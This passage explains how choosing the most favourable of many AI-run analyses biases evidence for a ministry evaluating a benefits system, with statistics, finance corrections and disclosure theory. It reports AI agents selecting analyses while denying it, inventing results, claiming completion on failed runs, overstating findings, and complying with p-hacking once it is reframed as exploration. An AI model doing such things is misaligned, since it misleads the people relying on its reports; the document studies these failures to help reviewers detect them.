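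The vendor may still put its favourite report first. Its choice depends only on reports that the ministry also holds, so the probability of that choice, given the reports, is the same whether or not the system works, and it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Senn (2008) quotes the statistician Philip Dawid making the general point that a Bayesian conclusion that already takes all the data into account is the same whether the analyst chose the quantity of interest before or after looking at the data. Frequentist statisticians, who judge a method by how often it errs over many repetitions, would generally still adjust for the choice, and having every report gives them the information they need to do so.

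### Two identical reports

One objection is that a report's validity doesn't depend on its history. Suppose two vendors of the same system submit identical reports, with the same data, code and estimate, but one vendor made a single run and the other made fifty and sent the best. A statistician who checks both reports will find them equally sound, so it seems odd for the ministry to believe one and discount the other.

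The objection is right that both reports are valid if the code does what the text describes and the specification is defensible. The other forty-nine runs cannot introduce an error into the second report. But the strength of a report as evidence depends on what other reports might have arrived. If the system did not work, the first vendor's report would have been unfavourable 80% of the time, while the second vendor would have found a favourable report more than 99.99% of the time. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) states the general principle that selecting which result to report changes its statistical properties, even when each candidate analysis is valid in isolation.

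Taking the size of the estimate into account makes the difference starker. Suppose that the runs' estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, centred on an improvement of 1 point if the system works and on zero if it does not, and that both reports show an improvement of 2 points. Write f₁ and f₀ for the probability densities of an estimate x in the two cases, and F₁ and F₀ for the probabilities that a run falls below x. For the best of n runs,

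likelihood ratio = (f₁(x) / f₀(x)) × (F₁(x) / F₀(x))^(n − 1).

The first factor is the evidence from a single run, which here favours the system by about 4.5 to 1. The second accounts for the other forty-nine runs, all of which must have come out lower. Each run falls below 2 points with probability 84% if the system works and 98% if it does not. That difference compounds over the forty-nine runs, so the ratio for the second vendor is about 0.003, or roughly 340 to 1 against the system. The same report now counts against the system because the best of fifty runs on a working system would normally have shown more than 3 points.

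How a report was chosen matters to a reader who relies on it instead of analysing the data, and this is how commissioned reports are usually used. A more careful version of the objection is that the ministry has the same data in both cases, so it should reach the same conclusions. That would be correct if the ministry had worked through the defensible specifications itself, since it could then set both reports aside.

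### How this differs from the stopping-rule dispute

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether it matters why a researcher stopped collecting data, and a vendor might appeal to those who say it doesn't. Suppose an inspector checks refusals one at a time and finds nine justified and three wrongful. To test whether justified refusals are more common than wrongful ones, the inspector computes a p-value. It is 0.073 if the plan was to check twelve cases, but 0.033 if the plan was to stop at the third wrongful refusal. Frequentists accept that the plan matters. Defenders of the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence depends only on how probable the hypotheses make the observed data, reply that the inspector saw the same twelve cases under either plan, so they support the same conclusion.

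Both sides assume that the reader sees all twelve. A vendor that repeats the analysis until it gets a favourable run and then hands over every run is in the inspector's position. If the first six runs were unfavourable and the seventh favourable, the likelihood ratio is 0.375^6 × 3.5, or about 100 to 1 against the system. Someone who accepts the likelihood principle would not care why the vendor stopped at seven.

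If the vendor hands over only the seventh report, the ministry learns that a favourable run eventually occurred. With no limit on the number of attempts, this was certain whether or not the system worked, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. With a system that does not work, the vendor would need five runs on average to get a favourable report. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that the likelihood principle itself leads to this result once the observation is correctly described as one convincing analysis among several, not one fixed in advance.

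### How far the estimate moves

Selection also exaggerates the size of an effect. If the runs' estimates follow a normal distribution, the highest of n exceeds the mean, on average, by a number of standard deviations that depends only on n. The last two columns of the table convert this into percentage points of wrongful refusals, for one question on which the runs nearly agree and one on which they do not.

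| Runs made | Average exaggeration (standard deviations) | If the runs' standard deviation is 0.5 points | If it is 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.6 | 6.5 |

The average exaggeration grows slowly with n because the best of n runs lies roughly at the level that one run in n exceeds, and the upper end of a normal distribution thins out quickly. One run in ten lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, one in a hundred more than 2.33, and one in a thousand more than 3.09. The average exaggeration is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations, where ln is the natural logarithm, even if the runs are not independent.

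Doubling the dispersion, by contrast, doubles every figure in the column. A ministry could therefore halve the exaggeration from twenty runs by halving the dispersion, for instance by fixing the definition of a wrongful refusal. To get the same result by limiting the vendor's runs, it would have to cut them from twenty to three or four and make sure the vendor complied.

### A correction from finance

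Investment analysts faced this problem long before AI systems wrote reports. They test trading strategies on past prices, a procedure called backtesting, and software lets them test millions. The usual measure of success is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of those returns. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposed a correction for analysts who report the best of many backtests.

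It first computes the Sharpe ratio that the best of N strategies with no skill would reach on average:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

N is the number of trials and V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and the constants γ and e are about 0.577 and 2.718. The expression in square brackets approximates the second column of the table above. At N = 20 it gives 1.90, while the exact value is 1.87.

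The second step asks how confidently the observed ratio, SR, exceeds that threshold:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²)]

T is the number of returns in the record, γ₃ measures how lopsided the returns are, and γ₄ measures how heavy-tailed they are. By convention, analysts look for a DSR of at least 0.95. With a single trial there is no search to correct for, so they just compare the strategy with the benchmark.

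In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) applied the correction to an AI agent that searched for trading strategies in US shares. A single piece of software recorded every backtest, so the count did not depend on anyone's memory. After 102 trials, the agent's best strategy had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding the shares. The threshold had risen to 1.21, which implies that the trials' Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48. The DSR was 0.86, but the same record would have scored above 0.99 if the agent had tried only that strategy. On the following four years of prices, which the agent had not seen, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.18 and returned 4.7%, while holding the shares returned 40.8%.

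The correction is conservative, and a low score does not show that a finding is false. Gencay repeated a smaller version of the search five times. All five winning strategies made money on the later data, but none had a DSR near 0.95. The correction also does not catch mistakes. When Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's prices, it had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and a DSR of 1.00. Similarly, counting runs would not reveal that a large improvement in a benefits evaluation came from a coding error.

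A presenter can understate the number of trials more easily than the variance. But the variance can be hard to estimate, because the trials may not all measure the same thing. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), which tests AI trading models, counts 545 trials, but most of them produced measures other than Sharpe ratios. It therefore uses the variance that a single Sharpe ratio would have from sampling error alone. With only 139 days of data, the threshold is a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 when annualized, and none of the strategies came close.

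The ministry could make a rough version of the same correction. Suppose the vendor reports a fall of 5 points in wrongful refusals, and the ministry knows that there were forty runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the typical run found nothing, selection alone would produce a fall of 4.3 points on average, so it could account for most of the reported improvement. Subtracting 4.3 leaves 0.7 points as an estimate of what a typical run found, which may itself be wrong. The ministry could learn the standard deviation from its own runs. The m-value of Miao and colleagues, the probability that an acceptable analysis would give a result at least as extreme, uses this kind of spread directly. But the ministry would not know how many runs the vendor had made unless the vendor disclosed it.

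### Runs that share data and choices

Runs on the same dataset share its chance features. If this year's claimants happened to have unusually simple cases, refusals will look better in all forty runs. In the extreme case where all runs agree, the best of twenty has the same value as a single run, 3.5. On real questions the value lies between 3.5 and the independent model's 1.01, and is closer to 1.01 the more the runs disagree.

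Selection also has less effect when the runs share most of their choices. Suppose the runs disagree only because half count appeals and half count internal reviews, and only appeals give a favourable result. The probability that at least one of four runs counts appeals is 1 − 0.5^4, or 94%. Thirty-six more runs can add only six percentage points, and they cannot make the estimate much more favourable, because every run that counts appeals finds about the same thing. When two outcomes are equally common, the higher one is one standard deviation above the mean, so the exaggeration can never exceed 1 standard deviation, whereas the normal model gives 1.87 for twenty runs. A single choice can dominate in practice, as the choice between shares and dollars did for Gao and Xiao.

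The normal model can also understate the exaggeration. If only 5% of runs take the favourable branch, that branch lies 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, and choosing the best of twenty runs exaggerates the result by 2.7 standard deviations on average. An unusual but defensible choice helps a vendor more than the overall spread of results suggests, and a vendor is more likely to find one by doing many runs.

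Analysts who want to keep the formulas can replace the number of runs with an effective number of independent runs. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) did this by sorting 2,304 backtests into nine groups that behaved alike. The multiplier in the threshold is about 3.5 for 2,304 independent trials and 1.5 for nine, so the grouping cuts it by more than half. A presenter can abuse this method by sorting the runs into too few groups, which makes the correction too small.

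### Choosing the best-made report

Picking the report with the highest quality score can still bias a vendor's conclusion if the score depends partly on the result, as it did in the systems that Luo and colleagues examined. Suppose the score and the estimate are jointly normal with correlation r, and both are measured in standard deviations from their means. A report's expected estimate is then r times its score. The best-scored of twenty reports scores 1.87 on average, so its estimate is too favourable by an average of r × 1.87, which is 0.56 standard deviations when r = 0.3.

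An honest search for quality would then bias the result about as much as openly choosing the more favourable of two runs. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the ministry would see an improvement 1.1 points larger than a typical run would find. At a correlation of 0.1, the bias falls to 0.19 standard deviations, which would rarely change a decision. The vendor can measure the correlation from its forty scores and estimates, and blind scoring should lower it.

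### When selection helps the reader

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, prove that a reader is not always worse off with a selected report than with a random one. They study a reader who must accept or reject a proposal after seeing either one random observation or the highest of k, and who knows which it is. A 2018 version of the paper describes how selection makes positive outcomes more likely but makes each one weaker evidence. The balance between the two depends on the shape of the noise, which is the part of an observation that does not come from the true effect.

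With normal noise, selection helps a reader who knows how to allow for it. In the earlier model, runs have a standard deviation of 1 and centre on 1 if the system works and on 0 if it does not. A ministry that sees one random run and accepts anything above 0.5 will accept a useless system 31% of the time and reject a working one 31% of the time. If it sees the best of twenty runs, it can raise its cutoff to 2.09, which still accepts 31% of useless systems but rejects only about 5% of working ones. The best of twenty varies only about half as much as a single run, because the highest values of a normal distribution crowd together, so it gives a more precise measurement once the ministry allows for the upward shift.

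Exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail, reverses the result. With the same standard deviation and the same 31% of useless systems accepted, the ministry wrongly rejects 16% of working systems with a random run and 36% with the best of twenty. The dividing line is the Gumbel distribution, for which selection shifts every value by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. Using a precise definition of thinner and thicker tails, Di Tillio and colleagues show that more selection in this setting always helps the reader if the noise has a thinner upper tail than the Gumbel, and always harms the reader if the tail is thicker.

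They also find that when noise is normally distributed and observations are cheap, a reader who pays for each observation they examine can do better by allowing selection and looking at only one. The presenter pays for the search, and the reader gains precision from it. For a ministry that has no time to read forty reports, this is a real argument for a declared best of forty over a single random run. A one-page table of all forty conclusions would be better still, since it would include the selected one and the ministry could ignore the rest.

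The ministry in the example meets few of the conditions. It would have to know the number of runs and how much their estimates vary to set the right cutoff. Errors in AI-written code can produce a few very large estimates, and that kind of tail makes selection harmful. When all the runs share some noise, as they do on a single dataset, Di Tillio and colleagues show that even selecting from unlimited runs reveals at most the true effect plus that shared noise.

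Not knowing that selection took place is a much larger problem. If the ministry mistakes the best of twenty runs for a single run and keeps its cutoff at 0.5, it will accept a useless system 99.9% of the time. Di Tillio and colleagues find that in some cases, a reader who doesn't realize an observation was chosen from two loses nothing, or even gains if they were inclined to reject a good proposal. But as the number of observations grows, an unsuspecting reader ends up accepting everything, and does no better than if they had decided without a report.

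## Who does the choosing, and whether a reviewer can tell

If the ministry's statisticians could recognise a selected report by inspecting it, they would not need to know how many runs the vendor had made. Whether the report contains any signs of selection depends on who did the selecting. The vendor may have done it, or a user's wording may have pushed the AI analyst towards a conclusion. The AI analyst may also pick out a striking result when nobody has asked for a particular answer.

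### Presenters, prompts and the AI analyst itself

The vendor can choose the most convenient analysis without the model's help. It can give all forty runs the same neutral instructions. Each run then receives an ordinary request and does ordinary work, so nothing triggers the model's safeguards.

A model's safeguards matter only when a presenter wants the model to do the searching. Asher, Malzahn, Persano and colleagues studied these safeguards in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026). Persano summarizes the core finding in Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger*, a collection of notes from a research network: models refuse an explicit request to p-hack but comply immediately when the same request is presented as legitimate exploration. Miao and colleagues, who cite the paper, add that a one-sided framing without such a request produced only modest shifts. The refusal therefore seems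 to depend on what the user calls the search. A presenter can learn to avoid the word "p-hack", and many users would never use it anyway, since asking for the strongest evidence in a dataset sounds like a normal request.

Sometimes the user has no conclusion in mind. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code data on 100 people and asked whether there were any interesting patterns. The agent checked all the pairwise correlations and group comparisons and returned the strongest significant one, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities a month (p = 0.019). Such a p-value is unremarkable after a search of that kind, because eleven unrelated variables make 55 pairs, and on average about one of those pairs reaches 0.019 by chance. The agent did mention how it had searched, but someone copying the finding into a slide could easily leave that out.

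An agent's account of its search is not always reliable. Gunsilius and colleagues found that some agents selected strongly among analyses while claiming not to. Some agents also tried to correct their p-values for the number of analyses they had run, but this did not restore the nominal error rate because they had chosen which analyses to run, and so which to count, after seeing the data.

AI systems that run many analyses do not necessarily select the most convenient one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the raw model calls and all the code from two projects carried out by agents. It found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more compelling, although 7 of 11 survey respondents had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. Some collaborators, however, thought that settling too early on a negative result came close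 to the same fault. Two projects are too few to show how common such selection is.

If an AI analyst did the selecting, the ministry can at least investigate by running the same system again. Gunsilius and colleagues base a correction on such reruns, but they have to assume that nobody revised the prompt in response to the results, because a person's choices cannot be rerun. For the same reason, their method does not cover a vendor who chooses among finished reports.

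### Five attitudes and 4,946 runs

Bertran and colleagues ran the largest experiment on steering. They combined three datasets, four models and five personas, which are passages in the instructions that give the analyst an attitude. One dataset was the football data on red cards. Another came from a randomised trial of whether AI assistance changes how long programmers spend on a task. The third was a long series of American election surveys, which the analysts used to test whether ideology and policy positions are more closely linked among people who watch more television news. In every case the instructions fixed the quantity to estimate.

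The standard persona had no view of the hypothesis. The negative persona suspected it was false. The positive persona was already convinced it was true and needed the result for a journal submission, but was also told to be open about the strength of the evidence. The confirmation-seeking prompt described the job as a stress test and told the analyst to search exhaustively, use one-sided tests, and present the most supportive defensible specification as the main result. The strong version added that the analyst must reach this goal by whatever means and must not mention the stress test in its report.

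Analyses run under the strong confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis more often than those run under the negative persona, on all three datasets and with all four models. The difference was 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial. Most of the difference came from asking for a search, since results under the negative and positive personas differed only modestly.

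The randomised trial had the largest gap, which is surprising because experiments usually leave analysts less room to disagree. Bertran and colleagues think the gaps probably reflect how strong each underlying effect is. Random assignment settles which groups to compare, but an analyst looking to support a hypothesis can still choose how to treat zero values, which covariates to include and what kind of model to fit.

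A separate AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then reviewed every run. It read the full transcript, including each command and its output, scored the analysis on thirteen dimensions and gave a verdict. This was necessary because in pilot runs some analysts had confidently reported results they had invented, and others had recalled the published findings on referees from training without analysing the data. The auditor passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs, or 67%. The table gives the percentage it excluded.

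| Model | Negative | Standard | Positive | Confirmation-seeking | Strong confirmation-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| All models | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

The auditor excluded 21% to 23% of runs under the three ordinary framings and 53% to 57% under the two confirmation-seeking ones, where it more often found specification searches and overstated conclusions. These exclusions narrowed the gap in support between personas but did not close it.

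The auditor's exclusion rate also depended on which model did the analysis. With Qwen3 Coder, it rose from 29% under the standard prompt to 84% under the strongest one. With Claude Haiku, it rose only from 29% to 32%. Either Haiku searched less aggressively or the auditor was worse at detecting its searching, and we can't tell which from the rates alone. Sonnet's low rates under ordinary framing are also ambiguous, because the auditor was the same model. Sonnet may have done better work, or a model may be less likely to exclude work that resembles its own.

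A pass from this auditor is weak evidence of how the presenter instructed the analyst. Across all models, 77% of runs passed under the standard prompt and 43% under the strongest one, so a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the standard prompt by only 1.8. A ministry that first thought the two prompts equally likely would still put the chance of the strongest one at 36% after a pass. If the vendor has a similar auditor, it can discard the failures before submitting a report. Under the strongest prompt, this takes an average of 2.3 runs per passing report, and the ministry then learns almost nothing about the prompt from its own audit.

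The points above concern a vendor that gives the AI leading instructions. If the vendor instead gives neutral instructions and then chooses among the finished analyses, an auditor who reads the transcript of the submitted run will find no search for a convenient result.

### How a stated belief becomes a result

Miao and colleagues gave each agent a short statement of belief and told it to analyse the data rigorously using its best judgment. They did not ask for any particular result. On two of the questions, the opposing personas disagreed about the direction of the effect. One of these was about immigration and support for the welfare state, and the other was about coffee and health. On the other two questions, one persona believed in an effect and the other doubted it. These were about social media and teenagers' mental health, and about body mass index and the balance between two groups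 of gut bacteria.

Twenty agents per persona worked on each question, 160 in total. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, with access to all earlier results, and then chose one of its hundred specifications as its headline finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so all 160 cost roughly $270.

The agents' findings followed their assigned beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the average estimates of the two sides differed by 0.020, or 72% of the 0.028 gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same surveys. The average Z-statistic, a measure of statistical significance equal to the estimate divided by its standard error, differed by 5.7 between the AI personas but by only 0.6 between the human teams. These figures include only analyses that passed a methodological review.

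Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. The opposing agents still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008. This disagreement could only have come from how the agents chose their analyses.

In the first round, the two sides had nearly identical averages on every question. The averages moved apart over the next nine rounds because each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next. For example, the notes of two agents working on the immigration data show that both had fitted almost the same simple regression and found small negative estimates. The agent opposed to immigration took these as consistent evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The agent in favour suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimates, and planned to add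 country fixed effects, which are terms that absorb whatever stays constant about each country.

Either response would look reasonable in a report. The problem is that only the unwelcome estimate led to a further check. Across the whole set of specifications, country fixed effects made a negative conclusion slightly more likely, so this check would not usually have helped the agent that proposed it. The measure of immigration mattered more. With other choices equal, using a measure of migration flow multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by about five, while using the share of foreign-born residents divided them by about nine. Agents with the pro-immigration persona had about twice the odds of using flow measures as agents with the opposing persona.

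The second stage was the final choice. On every question, the single specification an agent reported was closer to its assigned belief than the average specification from its tenth round. The agent chose among a hundred models much as the vendor chooses among forty reports, and the two choices can compound. An agent may try analyses that lean one way and report one that leans further, and the presenter may then send the report that leans furthest.

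Belief alone had much less effect in the experiments of Bertran and colleagues and of Alizadeh and colleagues. This may be because the design used by Miao and colleagues gave belief more chances to affect the result. They told the agents to recall their perspective at the start of every round, required them to vary seven kinds of choice, and made them name a single winner out of a hundred. But the experiments also used different models, which could account for the difference. A similar gap appeared when Miao and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate in advance, so freedom to define the question does not fully explain the gap. It also appeared when they replaced Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex.

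If a belief matters only when the agent conducts a long search, a user who mentions a hunch and asks for one analysis has little to worry about, but a user who then keeps asking for refinements is much closer to the design that produced the large gap.

### What the reviewers passed

Miao and colleagues had an AI agent check each of the 160 headline analyses for major errors and repair the statistical inference where necessary. A different system, Codex running GPT-5.4, then judged whether any remaining error was serious enough that a reader should not trust the estimate. It passed 137 of the 160 analyses, or 86%. Pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing personas on any of the four questions.

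Human reviewers were a little stricter. Miao and colleagues drew ten analyses from each question and had three people with doctoral-level statistical training judge each of the 40. The reviewers weren't told which persona had produced an analysis or that an AI had done the work. At least two of the three passed 31 analyses, or 78%. With only 40 analyses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 88%.

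The reviewers received only a description of the dataset and a structured summary of the outcome, exposure, sample, controls, model and method for computing standard errors. Miao and colleagues compare the level of detail to that of a typical publication, but the two sample summaries in the paper contain neither an estimate nor a conclusion. Reviewers working from summaries like these could not object to an exaggerated conclusion, and conclusions were what changed most when Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents for confirmation. The experiment therefore shows that the methods looked acceptable, but not that the full reports would have satisfied a reader who compared the text with the tables.

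Under their instructions, reviewers also could not count a different defensible measure, sample or model as a mistake. This rule kept them from failing an analysis for the choices that drove the result, so one could object that it guaranteed the outcome, though referees and government statisticians work under much the same rule. If the ministry rejected every evaluation that used a measure its own staff would not have picked, it would reject a lot of honest work.

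A more serious weakness is how little the human reviewers agreed with one another. Miao and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It averaged 0.30 between pairs of reviewers. Since the average reviewer passed 69% of analyses, this implies that a pair agreed about 60% of the time. Two reviewers who each passed 69% of analyses at random would agree 57% of the time. Three such reviewers would produce a majority pass for 77% of analyses, which almost exactly matches the real reviewers' figure.

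Miao and colleagues conclude from the pass rates that the opposing findings came from methodologically sound analyses. The low agreement weakens that conclusion, because approval from a panel that can barely tell the analyses apart is poor evidence that any of them is sound. But it hardly weakens the claim that matters to the ministry, which is that a selected report will probably pass review. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses (AC1 = 0.52), so its verdicts were at least related to the experts' judgment.

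The equal pass rates of opposing personas show that the review did not favour one side. A ministry would also want to know whether analyses chosen for their conclusion pass less often than analyses nobody chose, and these rates cannot show that because the agents on both sides had been steered. The nearest available comparison comes from the immigration question, where Miao and colleagues put every candidate specification through the same process, including those of a neutral persona. About 73% of the candidates survived (4,392 of roughly 6,000). Across the four questions, 86% of the headline analyses, which the agents had picked out, passed. The comparison is rough because the sets of questions differ, but it does not suggest that being chosen makes an analysis look worse.

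### When a check has power

A check can expose selection only if selected reports differ from others in whatever the check inspects. Its false-alarm rate is how often it flags a report from a vendor that made a single run and sent it unread. Its power is how often it flags a selected report. If the two rates are equal, the ministry learns nothing about selection from a flag.

Checking more of a report's facts catches more errors, but it doesn't help reveal that the report was selected for its conclusion if favourable reports contain no more errors than unfavourable ones. Suppose a report contains 200 checkable statements, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong, and the ministry's staff check 20 of them at random. They have a 33% chance of finding at least one error, whether the vendor ran the analysis once or picked the report from forty. Checking all 200 statements raises that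 chance to 98% in both cases.

The general condition is short. Write F for the event that a check flags a run and C for the event that the run's conclusion is favourable. If F and C are independent across runs, then

P(F | C) = P(F),

so a report chosen for being favourable is exactly as likely to be flagged as one chosen at random. Running the code again, looking up the citations and asking whether the specification is defensible all come close to meeting this condition when the favourable runs are as well made as the rest.

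The condition fails when mistakes tend to help the presenter. Suppose 5% of runs contain a coding error that always makes the benefits system look good, and 10% of the other runs are favourable for legitimate reasons. Then 34% of favourable runs contain the error. A reviewer who always spots the error will flag 34% of reports from vendors that pick at random among their favourable runs, but only 5% of reports from vendors that made one run. Checking the code therefore helps reveal selection, which is a good reason to do it when a report shows a surprisingly large effect.

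The check loses this power once the vendor runs it too. The vendor can then discard the reports with the error and submit a sound, favourable one. About one run in ten is both sound and favourable, so seven runs give an even chance of finding one. The reviewer would then flag none of the selected reports, but would still flag some from vendors that made a single honest run and did not look for errors. A ministry that treated clean reports as a sign of good faith would therefore reward the vendor that had selected its report.

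The vendor chooses reports by their conclusions, so the selected ones always differ from the others in what they conclude. But the ministry has only one conclusion and cannot tell from it alone whether it is unusual. Miao and colleagues therefore propose the m-value, which compares it with other acceptable analyses. The other difference is in the thirty-nine folders that the vendor kept. In *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, the blogger dyb summarizes the lesson of a working paper by Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres as "audit the ledger, not the survivor". The ledger is the record of everything the researcher tried, and the survivor is the result that reached the editor.

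A reviewer may still notice that a measure is odd or that the analysis changed between drafts. Gao and Xiao used AI agents to compare the analyses in published papers with the range of defensible alternatives, and found several cases where such information was useful. They caution that these patterns do not establish selective reporting or show what the researchers intended. An unusual measure may be the one a specialist would choose.

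### What auditors do catch

In practice, auditors do seem to catch a lot of searching. Bertran and colleagues' auditor excluded more than twice as many runs when the prompt asked for confirmation, and an AI reviewer in another experiment caught subtler cases. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents devised and carried out their own studies, and a reviewer re-ran every first draft. It reproduced the reported numbers in all five and gave each a 5 for verifiability, but asked for major revisions to four.

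In one of those drafts, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that gave different results. Another draft reported an improvement from adding text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as numbers. The agent's planned control tests with scrambled embeddings produced changes just as large. The agent had written a rule beforehand for qualifying the claim in such a case, but did not apply it in the abstract. After the review, the agent still reported an improvement but said the study had not established that the embeddings caused it.

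The reviewer did well to find both problems, which it would have missed by checking only the numbers. It found them because the discarded estimates, the plan and the control tests were all in the files of the run it was reviewing. Bertran and colleagues likewise describe access to the complete transcripts as critical for confirming that reported figures match the code's output, and reviewers can also use logs to find discarded analyses. An equally skilled reviewer has nothing to compare the abstract with when the unwelcome result is in another run's folder.

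The wording of a prompt can also steer an AI reviewer. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026) reports results from SocSci-Repro-Bench, a study of whether coding agents could tell reproducible social science findings from irreproducible ones. With a confirmatory prompt, Codex's accuracy on the reproducible findings rose from 62% to 74%, but its detection of the irreproducible ones fell from 90% to 60%. If each verdict was yes or no, Codex under the ordinary prompt was about six times as likely to pass a reproducible finding as an irreproducible one. Under the confirmatory prompt, it was less than twice as likely. A ministry that asks its AI reviewer to confirm that a vendor's evaluation is sound may therefore get a much weaker check than one that asks whether the evaluation is sound.

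Audits still help the ministry when a vendor selects the most favourable analysis. They remove invented results and coding errors, which cause some of the most extreme estimates, and so limit how favourable the remaining reports can be. Suppose the estimates of forty unaudited runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. The most favourable one then exaggerates the improvement by 4.3 points on average. If an audit rejects nine of the forty and reduces the standard deviation of the rest to 1.5 points, the average exaggeration falls to about 3.1 points. The vendor has to send a better analysis, but it can still choose the most favourable of the remaining thirty-one.

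## Disclosing every run

The most direct remedy is for the vendor to hand over all forty reports. If the ministry has every run, it loses no evidence, whichever report the vendor emphasizes. The ministry can check that the forty logs are genuine, but it can't easily check whether the vendor ran the analysis more than forty times.

### Which runs to disclose

Full disclosure means giving the reader a record of every run on the question, including any that the presenter abandoned. Each record should contain the prompt, the model version, the start and end times, the complete log and the conclusion. The ministry can then look for leading instructions in the prompt, try to repeat the run on the same model, and check the conclusion against the output in the log.

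Developers of AI research systems seldom publish this much. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined the public record of 24 systems and found released code for 83% of them, but found random seeds or execution traces, which a reader needs to reproduce a run, for only 38%. A reader who has only the code can repeat the analysis the developer chose to publish but cannot see what else the system tried.

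A vendor could get round a loosely worded rule by deciding that some runs do not count. Under a workable test, a run counts if it used the real data and anyone with a say in the choice of report could have learned its result. The vendor can therefore leave out pilot runs on invented claims. It should disclose a pilot on the ministry's actual claims, whatever the run was called at the time, because that pilot has a conclusion like any other run. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists two related ways to bias a result: making a variable number of runs and reporting only some of them, and removing runs by criteria chosen afterwards.

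Crashed runs belong in the record too, because a vendor could stop a run that was heading toward an unwelcome result and call it a crash. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), an experiment on whether a Claude model adopts false claims, shows how to handle them. Two of its runs stopped after three connection failures in a row. The experimenters closed and archived both, and registered the replacements separately with new seeds. They also confirmed the fault outside the experiment before restarting, so a disappointing result could not have been the reason.

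The vendor cannot rely on the agent's closing message to tell which runs failed. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a test of ten models on complete scientific workflows in Claude Code. Of 849 failed runs, 641 ended with a message that the work was complete.

Subcontractors create another gap in disclosure. If a consultancy makes twenty runs for the vendor and passes on one, the vendor can truthfully declare that it received a single report. The duty to disclose therefore has to cover everyone who works on the question for the vendor, and the vendor's contracts have to require them to hand over every run.

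The hardest case is a run made before the question was settled. Suppose the vendor analyses all applicants, finds no improvement, and then suggests that the ministry ask about new applicants only. The early runs were for a different question, so leaving them out isn't selecting among reports. But their results may have prompted the change, and the ministry would want to know that. The record should start when the vendor first gets the data, with runs on earlier versions of the question listed separately.

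### When silence counts against the presenter

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a seller can prove what it knows but need not reveal it. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that buyers will expect any information the seller withholds to be unfavourable to the product. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result the same year.

Suppose the ministry knows that the vendor made exactly one run, and that it found a fall in wrongful refusals of between 0 and 10 points, with all values equally likely. If vendors with results below 5 stayed silent, the ministry would take silence to mean a result of about 2.5 points on average. A vendor with a result of 4 would then do better by disclosing it. Once every vendor above 2.5 had done so, the ministry would take silence to mean about 1.25 points, and a vendor with a result of 2 would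 gain by disclosing. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a vendor with the worst possible result has nothing to gain from disclosure.

The same reasoning applies to several runs if the ministry knows how many there were. If a vendor made five runs and shows only the four favourable ones, the ministry can infer that the fifth was unfavourable, since the vendor would otherwise have shown it too.

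Unravelling stops when the reader does not know how much evidence exists. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces this through several models, beginning with Ronald Dye's 1985 model, in which the sender may have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. A sender with bad news can then pass for a sender with no news. *News Management and the Value of Firms* (Shin, 1994) analyses firms that never lie but choose which news to disclose, much as the vendor does.

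A small example shows who gains and who loses. As before, a run is favourable with probability 0.7 if the system works and 0.2 if it does not, and the ministry starts at even odds. The vendor shows every favourable run and hides the rest. The table gives the probability the ministry should assign to the system working after one favourable report.

| What the vendor did | The ministry knows the number of runs | The ministry thinks one run and two runs equally likely |
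|---|---|---|
| Made one run, which was favourable | 78% | 68% |
| Made two runs, of which one was favourable | 57% | 68% |

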